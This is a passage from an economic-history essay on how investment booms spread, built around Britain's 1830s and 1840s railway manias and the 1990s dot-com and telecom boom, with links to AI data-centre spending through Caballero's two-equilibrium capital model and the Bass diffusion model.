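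Sceptics may also invest because they expect the boom to continue. *Bubbles and Crashes*, a 2003 paper by Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier, models this behaviour. In the model, investors discover one after another that prices are too high, but none knows how many others have already noticed. Prices collapse only when enough of them sell, so each can profit by staying in for a while after learning the truth. Suppose shares rise by 20% a year during the boom and would lose 40% in a crash, while safe assets pay 5%. Holding shares for another year beats safe assets on average if the chance of a crash that year is below 25%. Investors end up selling together when a public event makes them expect others to sell, even if the event itself matters little.

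An investor who doubts AI can still try to profit from the boom by buying shares, which can be sold in seconds. It is harder to do this by building a data centre, because the owner can't get out before the crash. Investors who remain sceptical are therefore more likely to be shareholders and bond traders than companies that build, though a company can take advantage of the boom by selling new shares to pay for construction. Counting these sceptics as converts would make belief in AI look stronger than it is, because they could withdraw their money without changing their minds.

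### Optimism that leaves something behind

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi explained how share prices can rise and then fall even when investors are rational and the technology is real. At first only a few companies use the technology, so its failure would hurt few people, and uncertainty about how good it is can make their shares very valuable. As it becomes likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, everyone becomes exposed to its risks. Investors then demand a higher return for bearing those risks, and share prices fall.

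But share prices matter for capex only if companies respond to them. If they don't, as Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *The Stock Market and Investment*, pointed out, mistaken prices merely move wealth from some investors to others. Caballero assumes that companies do respond, according to the rule

K̇/K = ψ log q − δ

where K is the capital stock, K̇/K is its growth rate, ψ is the strength of the response and δ is the rate at which equipment wears out. Here q is Tobin's q, the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it, and has nothing to do with the q in the Bass model. In Caballero's numerical example, ψ is 0.4 and δ is 5% a year. Capital then shrinks by 5% a year when q is 1, holds steady at about 1.13 and grows by 11% a year at 1.5. The response is probably weaker at a company that pays for data centres out of its own cash than at one that has to sell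 shares or borrow.

Investors in the model start out believing that AI capital earns an extra return, x₀, which it does not in fact earn. As evidence fails to confirm this, the belief fades according to

x = x₀ / (1 + h₀t)

where h₀ is the initial speed of learning. The investors need not be foolish. They may have made a reasonable guess about a new technology that turned out badly.

The model is unusual because its economy can settle at either of two levels of capital. AI capital does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital, who save more as they get richer. Their savings push interest rates down, and at lower interest rates a larger capital stock is profitable. The high level can therefore sustain itself once the economy reaches it. A spell of excessive optimism can move the economy there from the low level, but accurate beliefs never would, because the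 high valuations needed along the way are not justified while capital is scarce.

The outcome then depends on how long the optimism lasts. In the example, capital has to grow by about 11% before it can continue to about 33% above its starting level without any help from optimism. Caballero runs the model twice, each time with investors who initially expect five percentage points of extra return. When that belief takes 20 years to halve, the economy reaches the high level. When it halves in a year, valuations crash too soon, companies replace less equipment than wears out, and capital sinks back to where it began. The belief can shrink without ending the expansion, since 0.29 percentage points are enough at the start to keep the high level within reach, and the amount needed falls to zero as AI capital builds up. These numbers are illustrative and don't show how long optimism about AI would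 really have to last.

Caballero's result suggests that staggered conversion could matter because it gives capital more time to build up. If lenders become optimistic just as venture funds become less so, money keeps flowing for longer than any one group's optimism would last. This is an extrapolation, because the model has only one kind of investor.

The model also makes interest rates harder to use as evidence. Optimism drives the boom, but it also increases the demand for funds, so interest rates rise across the economy. To tell whether lenders have converted, one has to compare the rates AI borrowers pay with those paid by other borrowers of similar quality. The gap should narrow as lenders convert, whatever happens to rates in general.

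### Telling contagion from common evidence

The three investors at the start of this section never influenced each other. Suppose there are thousands like them, all requiring 10% and all reading the same news. Their starting expectations follow a bell curve with an average of 0% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Their conversion dates also follow a bell curve, with an average of year five and a standard deviation of two years. The table compares these dates with a Bass model in which p is 0.015 and q is 0.78.

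| Year | Converted, no contact between investors | Converted, Bass model with strong imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 49.6% |
| 7 | 84.1% | 83.1% |
| 9 | 97.7% | 96.0% |

The two curves are always less than two percentage points apart. An analyst who fitted the Bass model to the first group would conclude that imitation was more than 50 times as strong as independent conversion, even though nobody in that group imitated anyone. A good fit to an S-curve is therefore no evidence of contagion. Burnside and colleagues, who began with an epidemic model, found that they could also produce similar dynamics from people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

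Marketing researchers have mistaken a shared influence for contagion in real data. In the 1950s, a team of sociologists traced how doctors in four Illinois towns began prescribing tetracycline, a new antibiotic. The study became a classic example of contagion because doctors seemed to take up the drug after colleagues they knew had done so. In *Medical Innovation Revisited* (2001), Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reanalysed the data and controlled for how heavily drug companies had advertised, which earlier researchers had left out. The apparent contagion vanished, because the doctors had all been exposed to the same campaign. AI investors have much more in common than that, since they see the same model releases, earnings reports and sales pitches from banks.

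The doctors' case shows that even detailed records of who knew whom can mislead if they omit a shared influence, though it doesn't show that contagion is rare. Shiller and Pound tried to check for such an influence by asking investors when they had discussed their share most. If news were driving the interest, the dates should have bunched together, and they found very little bunching. But no company had more than 12 respondents, and they were recalling conversations from months or years before, so the test could easily have missed any bunching.

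A better test would compare investors who saw the same news but had different contacts. If conversion is contagious, an investor whose former colleagues have just converted should be more likely to convert than an equally doubtful one whose colleagues have not, even in months without news. If investors are instead responding to the same evidence, a measure of each investor's doubts taken before the boom should predict the order in which they convert, and knowing their contacts should not improve the prediction. This comparison can still mislead, because people tend to befriend others who already think like them.

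Reversals may show more clearly than conversions why investors move together. Suppose that after year seven, the news reaching the original three investors points to a return of zero. The third investor has only just converted and leaves within a year. The second stays for three years and the first for five, because by year seven they expect returns well above the 10% they require. So when investors respond to common evidence, the last to convert leave first. In a cascade, nearly everyone leaves at once, after news that seems too minor to justify it. If contagion works in reverse, investors leave soon after the people they know do, regardless of the order in which they converted.

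## Did Britain's railway booms spread by converting new investors?

Private investors paid for most of Britain's early railways, in booms that peaked in the mid-1830s and the mid-1840s. If investment waves come from converting sceptics, the boom of the 1840s should have brought in people who had stayed out in the 1830s, and they should have joined because they had changed their minds. Parliament printed the names of thousands of investors in the 1840s, so historians can check how many were new, but it is harder to find out why they invested.

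### The first backers

The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825, mainly to carry coal. When it ran over budget, its chief promoter, Edward Pease, raised more money from relatives and fellow Quakers and gained a controlling stake. By the end of the 1820s it was paying a dividend of only 5%. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) writes in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that its managers apparently seriously considered going back to horses.

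The Liverpool and Manchester Railway was a bigger gamble. The merchants behind it badly needed better transport, and they started before anyone knew whether horses, locomotives or fixed engines pulling ropes would haul the wagons. It cost two and a half times the first estimate of £510,000. These backers resemble the independent adopters in the Bass model, since there was hardly anyone for them to imitate. Unlike later shareholders, a merchant with cotton to move could gain from the line even if the shares did badly.

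Trials at Rainhill in 1829 proved that locomotives could run fast, and the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in September 1830. An early prospectus had not mentioned passengers, but by 1838 they supplied about half of the railway's revenue. In October 1830 the planners of a railway from Edinburgh to Glasgow expected to earn £17,600 a year from passengers, and by December they expected £48,000. Odlyzko attributes the jump mostly to news from Liverpool and Manchester, which makes this a rare case where we know both when a belief changed and what evidence changed it.

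### Two booms in figures

Parliament had to approve nearly every line, because promoters needed the power to force landowners to sell. The miles it authorised each year therefore show when investors were making new commitments. The table uses Odlyzko's figures. The share of gross domestic product (GDP) is based on his estimates of national income, which are rough for this period.

| Year | Miles authorised | Miles open | Construction spending | Share of GDP |
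|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1835 | 201 | 338 | £1.6m | 0.3% |
| 1836 | 956 | 403 | £3.3m | 0.6% |
| 1837 | 544 | 540 | £6.0m | 1.2% |
| 1838 | 49 | 743 | £10.7m | 2.1% |
| 1843 | 91 | 2,044 | £4.8m | 1.0% |
| 1844 | 805 | 2,148 | £5.0m | 1.0% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,441 | £13.1m | 2.4% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,036 | £30.0m | 5.2% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £43.9m | 7.3% |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,345 | £33.1m | 5.7% |
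| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £13.1m | 2.5% |

Spending in the first boom peaked at £11.0 million in 1839 and then fell for four years. It grew by 4% in 1844, 162% in 1845, 129% in 1846 and 46% in 1847. A single Bass wave can't produce this pattern, because its growth rate only falls, even if each investor spreads payments evenly over several years. Around 1844, either new people must have started investing or existing investors must have decided to commit far more.

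Few people foresaw the railway boom of the mid-1840s. In September 1843 the Economist wrote that "Most of the great lines in England are already executed." The president of the Institution of Civil Engineers had recently advised students not to count on finding work in Britain. By 1845 expectations were much too high. Odlyzko estimates that investors were setting out to build a network of more than 20,000 miles, but Britain had only 7,336 miles by 1852. The conversion hypothesis predicts that excessive pessimism will be followed by excessive optimism, but forecasters would also make these errors if they assumed that the recent past would continue.

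### Why spending peaked two years after share prices

Odlyzko's index of railway shares peaked at 167.9 in July 1845 and fell 64% to its low of 60.5 in October 1849. Construction spending peaked in 1847, about two years after share prices. In the 1830s the gap was about three years, from the excitement of 1835 and 1836 to the spending peak of 1839.

Part of the delay was procedural. Promoters drawn in by the excitement of summer 1845 had to submit their plans by 30 November. Parliament considered them in its 1846 session, work usually began about a year after approval, and construction took several more years.

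The way investors paid for shares also stretched out the spending. They bought railway shares partly paid, putting down a small deposit and promising the rest. The company made "calls" for further instalments, typically of a few pounds every few months. Anyone who didn't pay could face a lawsuit or lose the shares. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives the example of a £50 share in the London and South Western Railway, bought with a £2 deposit. By June 1835 its owner had paid £10 and could have sold the share for £5.50. An owner who met every call and took up a fair portion of each new share issue had paid £95.50 by the end of 1843 and held shares worth £172.

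Investors therefore decided in one year and paid over the next several. By January 1840 shareholders had put £18.0 million into a group of major lines, excluding three of the best established, and those shares had a market value of £14.9 million. Some owners elsewhere paid buyers to take their shares, to escape future calls for payment. Spending was then close to its peak, though many of the investors paying for it would probably not have signed up again.

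Shareholders could abandon a project if enough of them agreed, but investors of the 1830s rarely did. By the end of the depression in 1843, they had opened about 2,000 of the 2,200 miles authorised up to 1837. Of the roughly 9,800 miles that Parliament authorised between 1844 and 1848, only a little over half had been built by 1852. Construction after a crash therefore reflects both earlier commitments and what investors believe at the time.

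New authorisations follow investors' belief more closely than construction does. They fell from 4,538 miles in 1846 to 8 in 1850, although the railways worked as well as ever, which fits the conversion hypothesis. Construction boomed until 1847, and spending in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845.

### New to railways, but seldom new to investing

Odlyzko describes most investors of the 1840s as "new to share markets". *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) examines who they were, using two lists that Parliament printed from the contracts subscribers had signed. The 1845 list names all 24,844 people who subscribed to 209 railway schemes early in the boom. The 1846 list names about 12,500 people who subscribed £2,000 or more near the peak, across 556 schemes.

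Only 3,248 of the large subscribers at the peak had also subscribed in the earlier phase, so by this measure about three quarters were newcomers. But the 3,248 repeat investors were much richer, and promised 46.6% of the £205 million on the two lists combined. Even if they had promised all of that money at the peak, newcomers would still account for £26 million of the £121 million promised then, or just over a fifth. The true share must be higher, because the repeat investors promised some of their money in the earlier phase.

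Some of these newcomers already owned shares in older railways. Campbell and Turner found that 473 people who held Great Western Railway shares in 1843, nearly a quarter of its shareholders, later subscribed to new lines. They supplied 3.6% of the capital, and the Great Western was only one of several dozen existing companies. Directors of established railways supplied 15.3%, though the two groups may overlap. A good part of the boom therefore came from people who already believed in railways and decided to invest more. In the Bass model, this is an increase in M rather than a second pool.

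Campbell and Turner mainly dispute the popular picture of clergymen, widows and clerks throwing away their savings. Clergymen and women supplied just 1.2% of the capital on the subscription lists, while merchants supplied 30.7%, and gentlemen, nobles and military officers 34.3%. Many subscribers had bought other shares before. Campbell and Turner compared the Scottish subscribers with a list of all shareholders in Scottish banks and found 30.6% of them on it. Those people had promised 43.9% of the Scottish money. The real overlap was probably larger, because the same method found bank shares for only 45.2% of the subscribers who were bankers.

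This evidence counts against the idea that naive investors drove the boom, but much less against the conversion hypothesis. An Edinburgh merchant who had owned bank shares for years and bought his first railway shares in 1845 was an experienced investor and quite possibly a new convert. The hypothesis requires that new railway investors had previously declined to fund railways, whether or not they were experienced.

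The lists also miss some of the people most likely to be novices. A list that starts at £2,000 leaves out people like the Brontë family, who lived on about £200 a year. It also leaves out people who bought shares second-hand. False names seem to be a smaller problem, since a parliamentary inquiry found only four among one company's 1,101 subscribers.

The Great Western's shareholder registers fill part of this gap. Campbell and Turner compared its shareholders in February of 1843, 1845 and 1848. They counted people who held shares in 1843 but had sold by 1848 as gainers, and those who joined after 1843 and still held shares in 1848 as losers. After allowing for other differences, there were about 2.3 losers for every gainer among women and 1.5 among men. Merchants were more often gainers. The people who joined late and stayed too long were therefore somewhat more likely to be inexperienced,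 as one would expect if cautious or poorly connected investors convert last. A simpler explanation for some of this pattern is that the company paid an 8% dividend in 1845, which would attract anyone living on investment income.

At least one prominent sceptic ended up investing. In 1836 the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill thought it absurd to suppose that the Great Western and the London and Southampton railways could both pay. By the end of 1843 both were paying very well, and Odlyzko lists Mill among the investors of the 1840s. Mill had never doubted that railways were useful, only that shareholders would profit, so he seems to have acquired what we call commercial belief. This single case doesn't show how common such conversions were, or whether the dividends persuaded Mill.

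### What changed between the booms

Fast locomotives, the great technical milestone, came before the first boom, and no comparable breakthrough came between the first boom and the second. In 1837 the economist John Ramsay McCulloch doubted that half of the planned lines would become profitable for a long time unless someone found a much cheaper way to build them. Nobody did, and most lines cost about twice their estimates, yet almost all were paying acceptable dividends by 1843. Engines did get better in the meantime, and the satirist William Aytoun wrote in 1845 of the "vast improvements" to them. But Odlyzko deliberately leaves technical progress out of his account, so we can't judge from his work how much it contributed.

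But engineers had shown that railways worked over long distances. When Parliament approved the 112-mile London and Birmingham Railway in 1833, the best evidence for it was a 30-mile line. The whole route opened in 1838, and by 1843 a recognisable network connected most large English cities. A parliamentary committee chaired by William Gladstone noted in 1844 that promoters expected lower costs and could estimate them with more certainty. This was technical evidence of a kind, but it came from running railways rather than from a new invention.

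Profits changed more visibly. At the start of 1843, dividends on 52 established railways averaged 4.3% of the money shareholders had paid in. By July 1847, they averaged 7.3%. Safe government bonds paid about 3%. Passenger receipts on the ten largest railways rose by 41% between 1843 and 1846, while their mileage rose by only 25% (Campbell 2012, *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*). Third-class traffic nearly tripled as fares fell.

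Revenue could persuade people to invest, but it was too small to fund the boom. Britain's railways took in £8.4 million in 1847, before expenses, and construction that year cost more than five times as much. Most of the money had to come from outside railway earnings. Odlyzko also calculates that the railway workforce of 1847 was about twice the size of the British Army, so labour was evidently available once there was money to pay for it.

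Other conditions made investors more willing to invest in railways. The harvests of 1843 and 1844 were good after years of bad ones. In April 1844, 3% government bonds rose to their face value for the first time in over a century, and savers looked for higher returns elsewhere. Many of the alternatives had failed, including most of the banks that promoters had launched in the 1830s, and several American states had refused to repay British lenders. Landowners who had once fought railways now thought the lines raised the value of land.

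Deposit rules also affected how much investors could subscribe. Parliament had cut the required deposit from 10% to 5% shortly before the boom, and restored it to 10% during it. An investor with £100 in cash could sign up for £1,000 of shares with a 10% deposit, or £2,000 with a 5% deposit. Subscriptions could therefore double without anyone becoming more optimistic, which makes them an imperfect measure of investors' belief.

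Newspapers mainly supplied facts that investors could use, and they don't seem to have spread enthusiasm. Campbell, Turner and Walker (2012), in *The role of the media in a bubble*, found no evidence that the mood of press coverage made the boom worse or ended it. Emily Brontë, who was an investor, read every paragraph and advertisement about railways that she could find, according to her sister Charlotte. She lived in a remote parsonage and saw few people, so word of mouth is an unlikely explanation for her interest. It is much more plausible for merchants in Manchester or London. Campbell and Turner found that 34.7% of investments went to lines with a terminus in the investor's own county, which might reflect neighbours talking, good local knowledge or a wish for a nearby station.

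### Were the investors of the 1840s being reasonable?

Campbell argues that investors priced railway shares reasonably, within limits. He found that in 80 of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, shares in established railways were unusually expensive for the dividends they paid, compared with shares in 22 large companies in other industries. The difference disappeared once he took account of how dividends grew over the next several years. Investors seem to have predicted short-term dividends well and priced railways much like other companies, but they failed to predict what would happen later.

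This is good evidence against the view that investors were acting irrationally. But it applies to companies that were already running trains in 1843, and much of the new money went into lines that did not exist yet. It also takes for granted that investors looked only a short way ahead. An accurate forecast of next year's dividend was of little use to someone investing in a line that would take years to build.

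Pástor and Veronesi argue that share prices fall as the whole economy becomes exposed to a new technology's risks. That does not seem to fit the railway boom of the 1840s. In *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, Campbell and Turner (2010) tested the explanation on daily share prices from 1843 to 1850 and found little evidence for it.

Odlyzko is much harder on the investors. He argues that by mid-1846 anyone could have worked out from public figures that a network of the planned size would not find enough traffic. Investors were hoping for profits of 10%, although the official projections for the new lines averaged only about 7%. Even those proved too high. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30 to 40% lower, and running the trains used up 50% of revenue instead of 40%. Taking 35% for the shortfall in revenue, the return works out as

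7% × 0.65 × (0.50 / 0.60) / 1.50 ≈ 2.5%

which is less than government bonds paid. No single error would have been fatal, but they multiplied.

The first boom helps to explain why investors ignored the warnings. People had given similar warnings in the 1830s, often with good arguments, and shareholders who ignored them had eventually done well. Odlyzko thinks this success played a key role in launching the second boom. It was real evidence that reached everyone, so investors could convert without catching enthusiasm from each other. But it came from lines that connected the largest cities, and many of the new lines would carry less traffic. Revenue per mile fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848.

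Some of the evidence was also false. George Hudson, who controlled several of the largest companies, paid dividends to existing shareholders out of newly raised capital. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) notes that historians often accuse railway companies of doing this. Where they did, companies could raise dividends and win converts without earning more profit.

The boom's end fits gradual disappointment better than a cascade's sudden collapse. Campbell's index of established railways fell by 18.4% between August and the end of November 1845, held steady through 1846 and then declined for years. Even the financial panic of autumn 1847 barely interrupted construction. But partly paid shares make this evidence hard to interpret, since an investor who lost faith could not always get out of the investment.

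*The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) reports that a third boom in the 1860s added about as many miles as the second, although the Economist had described railways in 1855 as great commercial failures. Odlyzko attributes the third boom to opaque accounting, looser regulation and new financial arrangements that brought in money "by stealth". If so, much of the money may have come from people who did not realise how much they were risking, which fits poorly with the idea that the boom spread by persuading sceptics.

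### Comparisons with AI

Historians and commentators disagree about how much we can learn about AI from the railways. The columnist Adrian Wooldridge (2025), in *AI's Future May Be Written in Railroads' Past*, sees "extraordinary parallels" between the two booms. Odlyzko is unconvinced, and told Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, that people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for, whereas with generative AI "we are losing contact with reality."

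His own research shows that forecasts for railways had a much firmer basis. Planners in the 1830s counted the people who already travelled by coach and assumed that a railway would multiply the number. The 1838 forecast for the Edinburgh and Glasgow line was £82,600 a year in passenger revenue, and the line earned £82,300 in 1844–45. The method's errors happened to cancel out, and few forecasts were this close, but investors did have existing traffic to count. Even so, a few years later they badly misjudged how much railway the country could support.

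The money also came from different sources, with almost all of it supplied by individuals. There were no large pension or mutual funds, and insurance companies and university endowments invested in land and government debt instead. William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, told Harford that the crash of the 1840s did limited damage because banks had stayed out of the boom. The railway booms can therefore show that a second wave drew in many people who had been absent from its early stages, but not whether institutions with different rules convert one after another.

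## Did the internet and telecom boom of 1995 to 2002 spread the same way?

There were two internet booms. Investors bid up the shares of companies that did business online, and telecom companies laid optical fibre and installed switching equipment to carry the traffic they expected. The telecom boom is more like the building of AI data centres, because investors could trade dot-com shares many times without anyone building anything. But the records of who bought and sold are much better for the share boom, so the order in which investors acted is clearer there.

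### The shares and the cables

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch date the start of the share boom to 9 August 1995, when the browser company Netscape listed its shares. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, closed at 1,005 that day, peaked at 5,132 on 10 March 2000 and had fallen to 1,185 by 23 September 2002. According to NYU Stern's *Letter from the Dean*, internet companies made up 6% of the value of all listed American companies and 20% of share trading in February 2000, though most had no profits. The online toy shop eToys was worth $7.7 billion that month, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, whose revenue in a single day matched eToys' revenue for all of 1999.

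The telecom boom started later. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date it from 1997 to 2000 and argue that it can't be understood without the changes in technology and regulation. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) puts spending on fibre at over $100 billion over roughly five years, a total equal to about 1% of one year's GDP. Total American telecom investment, which also includes local lines, mobile masts and switches, was much larger. It peaked at roughly 1.5% of GDP in 2000, or about $150 billion, and had roughly halved by 2003. By comparison, Britain spent 7.3% of its GDP on railway construction in 1847.

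Researchers disagree about how much of this was wasted. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes an estimate by Odlyzko, the historian of the railway booms, that companies spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in America and another $50 billion elsewhere. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* counted only the miles that each company owned and concluded that physical building had not been excessive. Many carriers had swapped or leased capacity on each other's cables, so several "national networks" could share the same route. Both could be right, because a count of route miles doesn't show how many strands of fibre each company laid along each route.

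### A growth rate that was out of date

Telecom companies justified much of their building by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly 13-fold a year. Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, then his colleague at the telephone company AT&T, gathered what traffic data they could find. The table gives their estimates for the American backbone, the main long-distance lines. The last column shows what traffic would have been if it had grown at the claimed rate from the middle of their 1997 estimate.

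| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days from 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,250 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 41,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 512,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 6,400,000 |

The claim had been true in 1995 and 1996, when traffic grew about a hundredfold, doubling every 110 days. In early 1997 growth dropped back to about 100% a year, the rate of the early 1990s, but people went on quoting the old figure. A company that used it in 1997 to plan its network for 2000 would have built roughly 200 times too much capacity.

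Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth* that anyone could have checked the claim that traffic was doubling every three months with simple arithmetic. At that rate, traffic would have grown almost 17 million times from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. With 500 million users, each would have had to average 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most people had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

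Odlyzko admitted that his evidence was often circumstantial, because most carriers kept their traffic figures secret. The consultancy RHK put traffic growth at about 200% a year, twice his estimate. Even that was far below the roughly 1,150% a year needed for traffic to double every 100 days.

The claim seems to have come from UUNET, a large network owned by the telecom company WorldCom. Odlyzko (2010) traced its sources in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers. An April 1998 report by the US Department of Commerce credited the estimate to UUNET and cited a white paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited UUNET's Mike O'Dell. TaoSecurity found a different source in the report's citations, a telephone interview with someone at the research firm J.D. Power. O'Dell and some other engineers later remembered the claim as a doubling every nine months, but Odlyzko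 had never seen that version in writing.

O'Dell's later statements were mostly about capacity. In May 2000 O'Dell said that UUNET's capacity was doubling every four months, and at the end of that year wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity was growing eightfold. At those rates, the share of the network in use would fall by three quarters every year, so UUNET's own figures pointed to a glut.

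Well-placed people repeated the claim. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences* (2010), also by Odlyzko, argues that the authorities who might have restrained a bubble were often among the most gullible. James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, used the claim to argue for investing. When discussing results for the third quarter of 2000, he told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, so the supply of fibre could not possibly meet demand in the next few years. If that had been right, any cable would have found customers at a good price.

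Even a correct traffic forecast would not have guaranteed a profit, because the price of capacity was falling fast. If traffic doubles in a year and the price per unit of traffic halves, revenue stays the same.

### The engineers who knew better

Odlyzko asked the engineers on the mailing list what they had believed during the boom. In another message, Young (2010) reproduces a summary of their answers. People who had entered the industry late, or had worked for small internet providers, generally took the claim seriously. Some had seen their own company's traffic grow 30-fold in a year. Veterans at large networks were convinced by the late 1990s that it was false, because they could see how much traffic they exchanged with UUNET and equipment suppliers told them what UUNET was buying.

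The veterans didn't dispute the claim in public. Managers at Genuity, a smaller carrier, decided that contradicting it would make people suspect the company of losing customers. Others didn't want to embarrass a member of a small professional community. The claim was also useful, since few people look closely at an expansion plan when the market is growing very fast.

At the end of 2000, AT&T's internet division was still telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. At a meeting, Odlyzko persuaded its managers that traffic was only about doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so it was gaining market share, yet many people at the meeting seemed disappointed. They had been using the story that AT&T was falling behind to get more money from the parent company.

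This matters for the conversion hypothesis because a division head who wanted a bigger budget didn't have to believe in tenfold growth, as long as the executives who approved the budget did. The doubters at AT&T and elsewhere had good evidence, but they didn't control the capital and had little to gain from sharing that evidence with the people who did. This also fits the competition explanation, since much of the persuasion relied on fear of losing ground to a rival. However, the evidence for this account comes from recollections about ten years later by people who chose to reply.

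Network construction also made the claim more believable. Odlyzko's correspondents thought that traffic had slowed in 1997 partly because the networks were full and manufacturers couldn't supply equipment fast enough. Carriers then caught up by adding capacity very quickly in 1997 and 1998, which looked to outsiders like proof that demand was still growing extremely fast.

The Cato Institute's *Who Killed Telecom* offers a rival explanation in which belief matters less. It blames the FCC for crowding too many firms into the industry by giving newcomers cheap access to existing carriers' networks. This could explain why so many companies entered at once. It explains the fibre less convincingly, because a company that can rent someone else's network cheaply has less reason to build its own. The newcomers also still needed investors.

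### Who bought the shares

In *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, Griffin, Harris and colleagues used trading records to test the popular account that professionals bought early in the dot-com bubble and sold to a naive public just before the crash. They studied Nasdaq-listed computer-services companies, about 517 on an average day, and combined institutions' quarterly reports of their holdings with the exchange's records of individual trades. They classified more than 500 brokerages by their customers to separate institutional trades from private ones. The table shows who provided the new money, excluding company insiders and gains from rising prices.

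| Buyer | January 1997 to March 2000 | April 2000 to March 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions, by their own choice | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| Individuals, through mutual funds | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| Individuals, directly | 17.0% | 49.0% |
| Total | $159.0 billion | $74.6 billion |

Institutions did most of the buying in the boom. Individuals bought heavily in 1997 and the first half of 1999, but institutions were the main buyers from June 1999 until the peak. Individuals bought about $37 billion of shares directly in the year of the crash, when the technology index fell by 73%, compared with about $27 billion in the whole three years before it.

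Between March 1997 and March 2000, technology shares rose from 1.8% to 6.4% of institutions' portfolios and from 1.0% to 4.3% of individuals'. Much of that increase came from rising prices, but both groups held technology shares from the start and kept adding to them, so the figures don't show one group waiting for the other to finish buying. If sceptics were being converted, it was happening within both groups at the same time.

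Institutions were also the first to sell. Their net purchases peaked on 7 March 2000, and by the end of April they had sold shares worth 0.87% of the sector's market value. Customers of discount brokers kept buying as prices fell. Griffin and colleagues conclude that this best fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory that investors knowingly ride a bubble until enough of them sell together. But when investors respond to the same evidence, the last to be convinced are also the first to sell, and institutions did much of their buying late in the boom. The trading records alone can't distinguish speculators who knew they were riding a bubble from late converts who quickly lost faith.

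Two of their other tests suggest that investors were speculating. The first looked at six companies whose parents had sold some of their shares to the public. Each parent's remaining stake was worth more on paper than the whole parent company, so the subsidiary's shares were plainly too expensive. Institutions still bought these shares, adding 1.5% of the subsidiaries' market value on average, and switched to selling about 12 days before the prices corrected. The sample is tiny, but belief in the businesses does not easily explain these purchases.

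The second test compared days when a company had recently been in the news with days when it hadn't. Institutions bought rising shares on both kinds of day, and the pattern was only slightly weaker without news, so they weren't just reacting to public news faster than everyone else. They may have been following prices or each other, or acting on research that the newswires never reported.

### Sceptics who bought anyway

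In March 2000, technology shares made up 31% of hedge funds' share portfolios, compared with 21% of the whole market. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional clients, should have been the investors best able to spot a bubble and bet against it. The figures come from *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004), which followed 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000 using their quarterly reports to the American regulator. The paper defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales.

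The reports leave out short positions, which are bets that a price will fall, so the funds could also have been betting against the shares they reported owning. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked this by measuring how closely the funds' returns followed technology shares. For funds run by the five largest managers, the returns implied that technology made up 49% of their net investment in shares, so short positions were not cancelling out the holdings.

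The funds had first tried to get out of technology, cutting their holdings in early 1999, when Stanley Druckenmiller, the chief investment officer of Soros Fund Management, was predicting the crash. But prices kept rising, and in the third quarter of 1999 the funds raised technology from 16% to 29% of their portfolios, while its share of the market rose only from 14% to 17%. They probably had not all decided that internet companies were worth the price, since the companies' profits had not risen comparably. A chart of the funds' holdings would nonetheless look like a large group of sceptics converting within three months.

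The managers also sold individual shares before those shares collapsed. Their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, but they had no such advantage in other sectors. This suggests they were predicting other investors' enthusiasm, though talented managers who sincerely believed in the internet could have produced the same record. Being right too early was dangerous, as Tiger Management, the large fund with the least technology, did not survive until the crash. The 53 managers owned only about 0.3% of American shares, so their purchases can't have driven the boom.

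Younger managers behaved more like real converts. In *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles* (2009), Robin Greenwood and Stefan Nagel used age as a stand-in for experience and compared American mutual funds run by younger and older managers. Around the peak, younger managers held more technology stock than older ones running similar funds. Unlike older managers, they had increased their holdings as prices rose and reduced them as prices fell. Investors also poured money into the younger managers' funds before the peak, which gave their choices more effect. Only 12% of professional managers were under 35 in 1997, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch.

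A manager who has never lived through a crash may start with fewer doubts and need less good news to be convinced. Fear for one's reputation is a less likely explanation, because it would have led young managers to hold about as much in technology stocks as their colleagues did, and they held more.

None of these studies measured how much of the money reached companies that were building something. Griffin and colleagues found that about a third of the new supply of technology shares up to March 2000 came from companies listing for the first time. Another 17% came from insiders selling their own shares, which raised no money for the companies.

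### Which technologies attract bubbles

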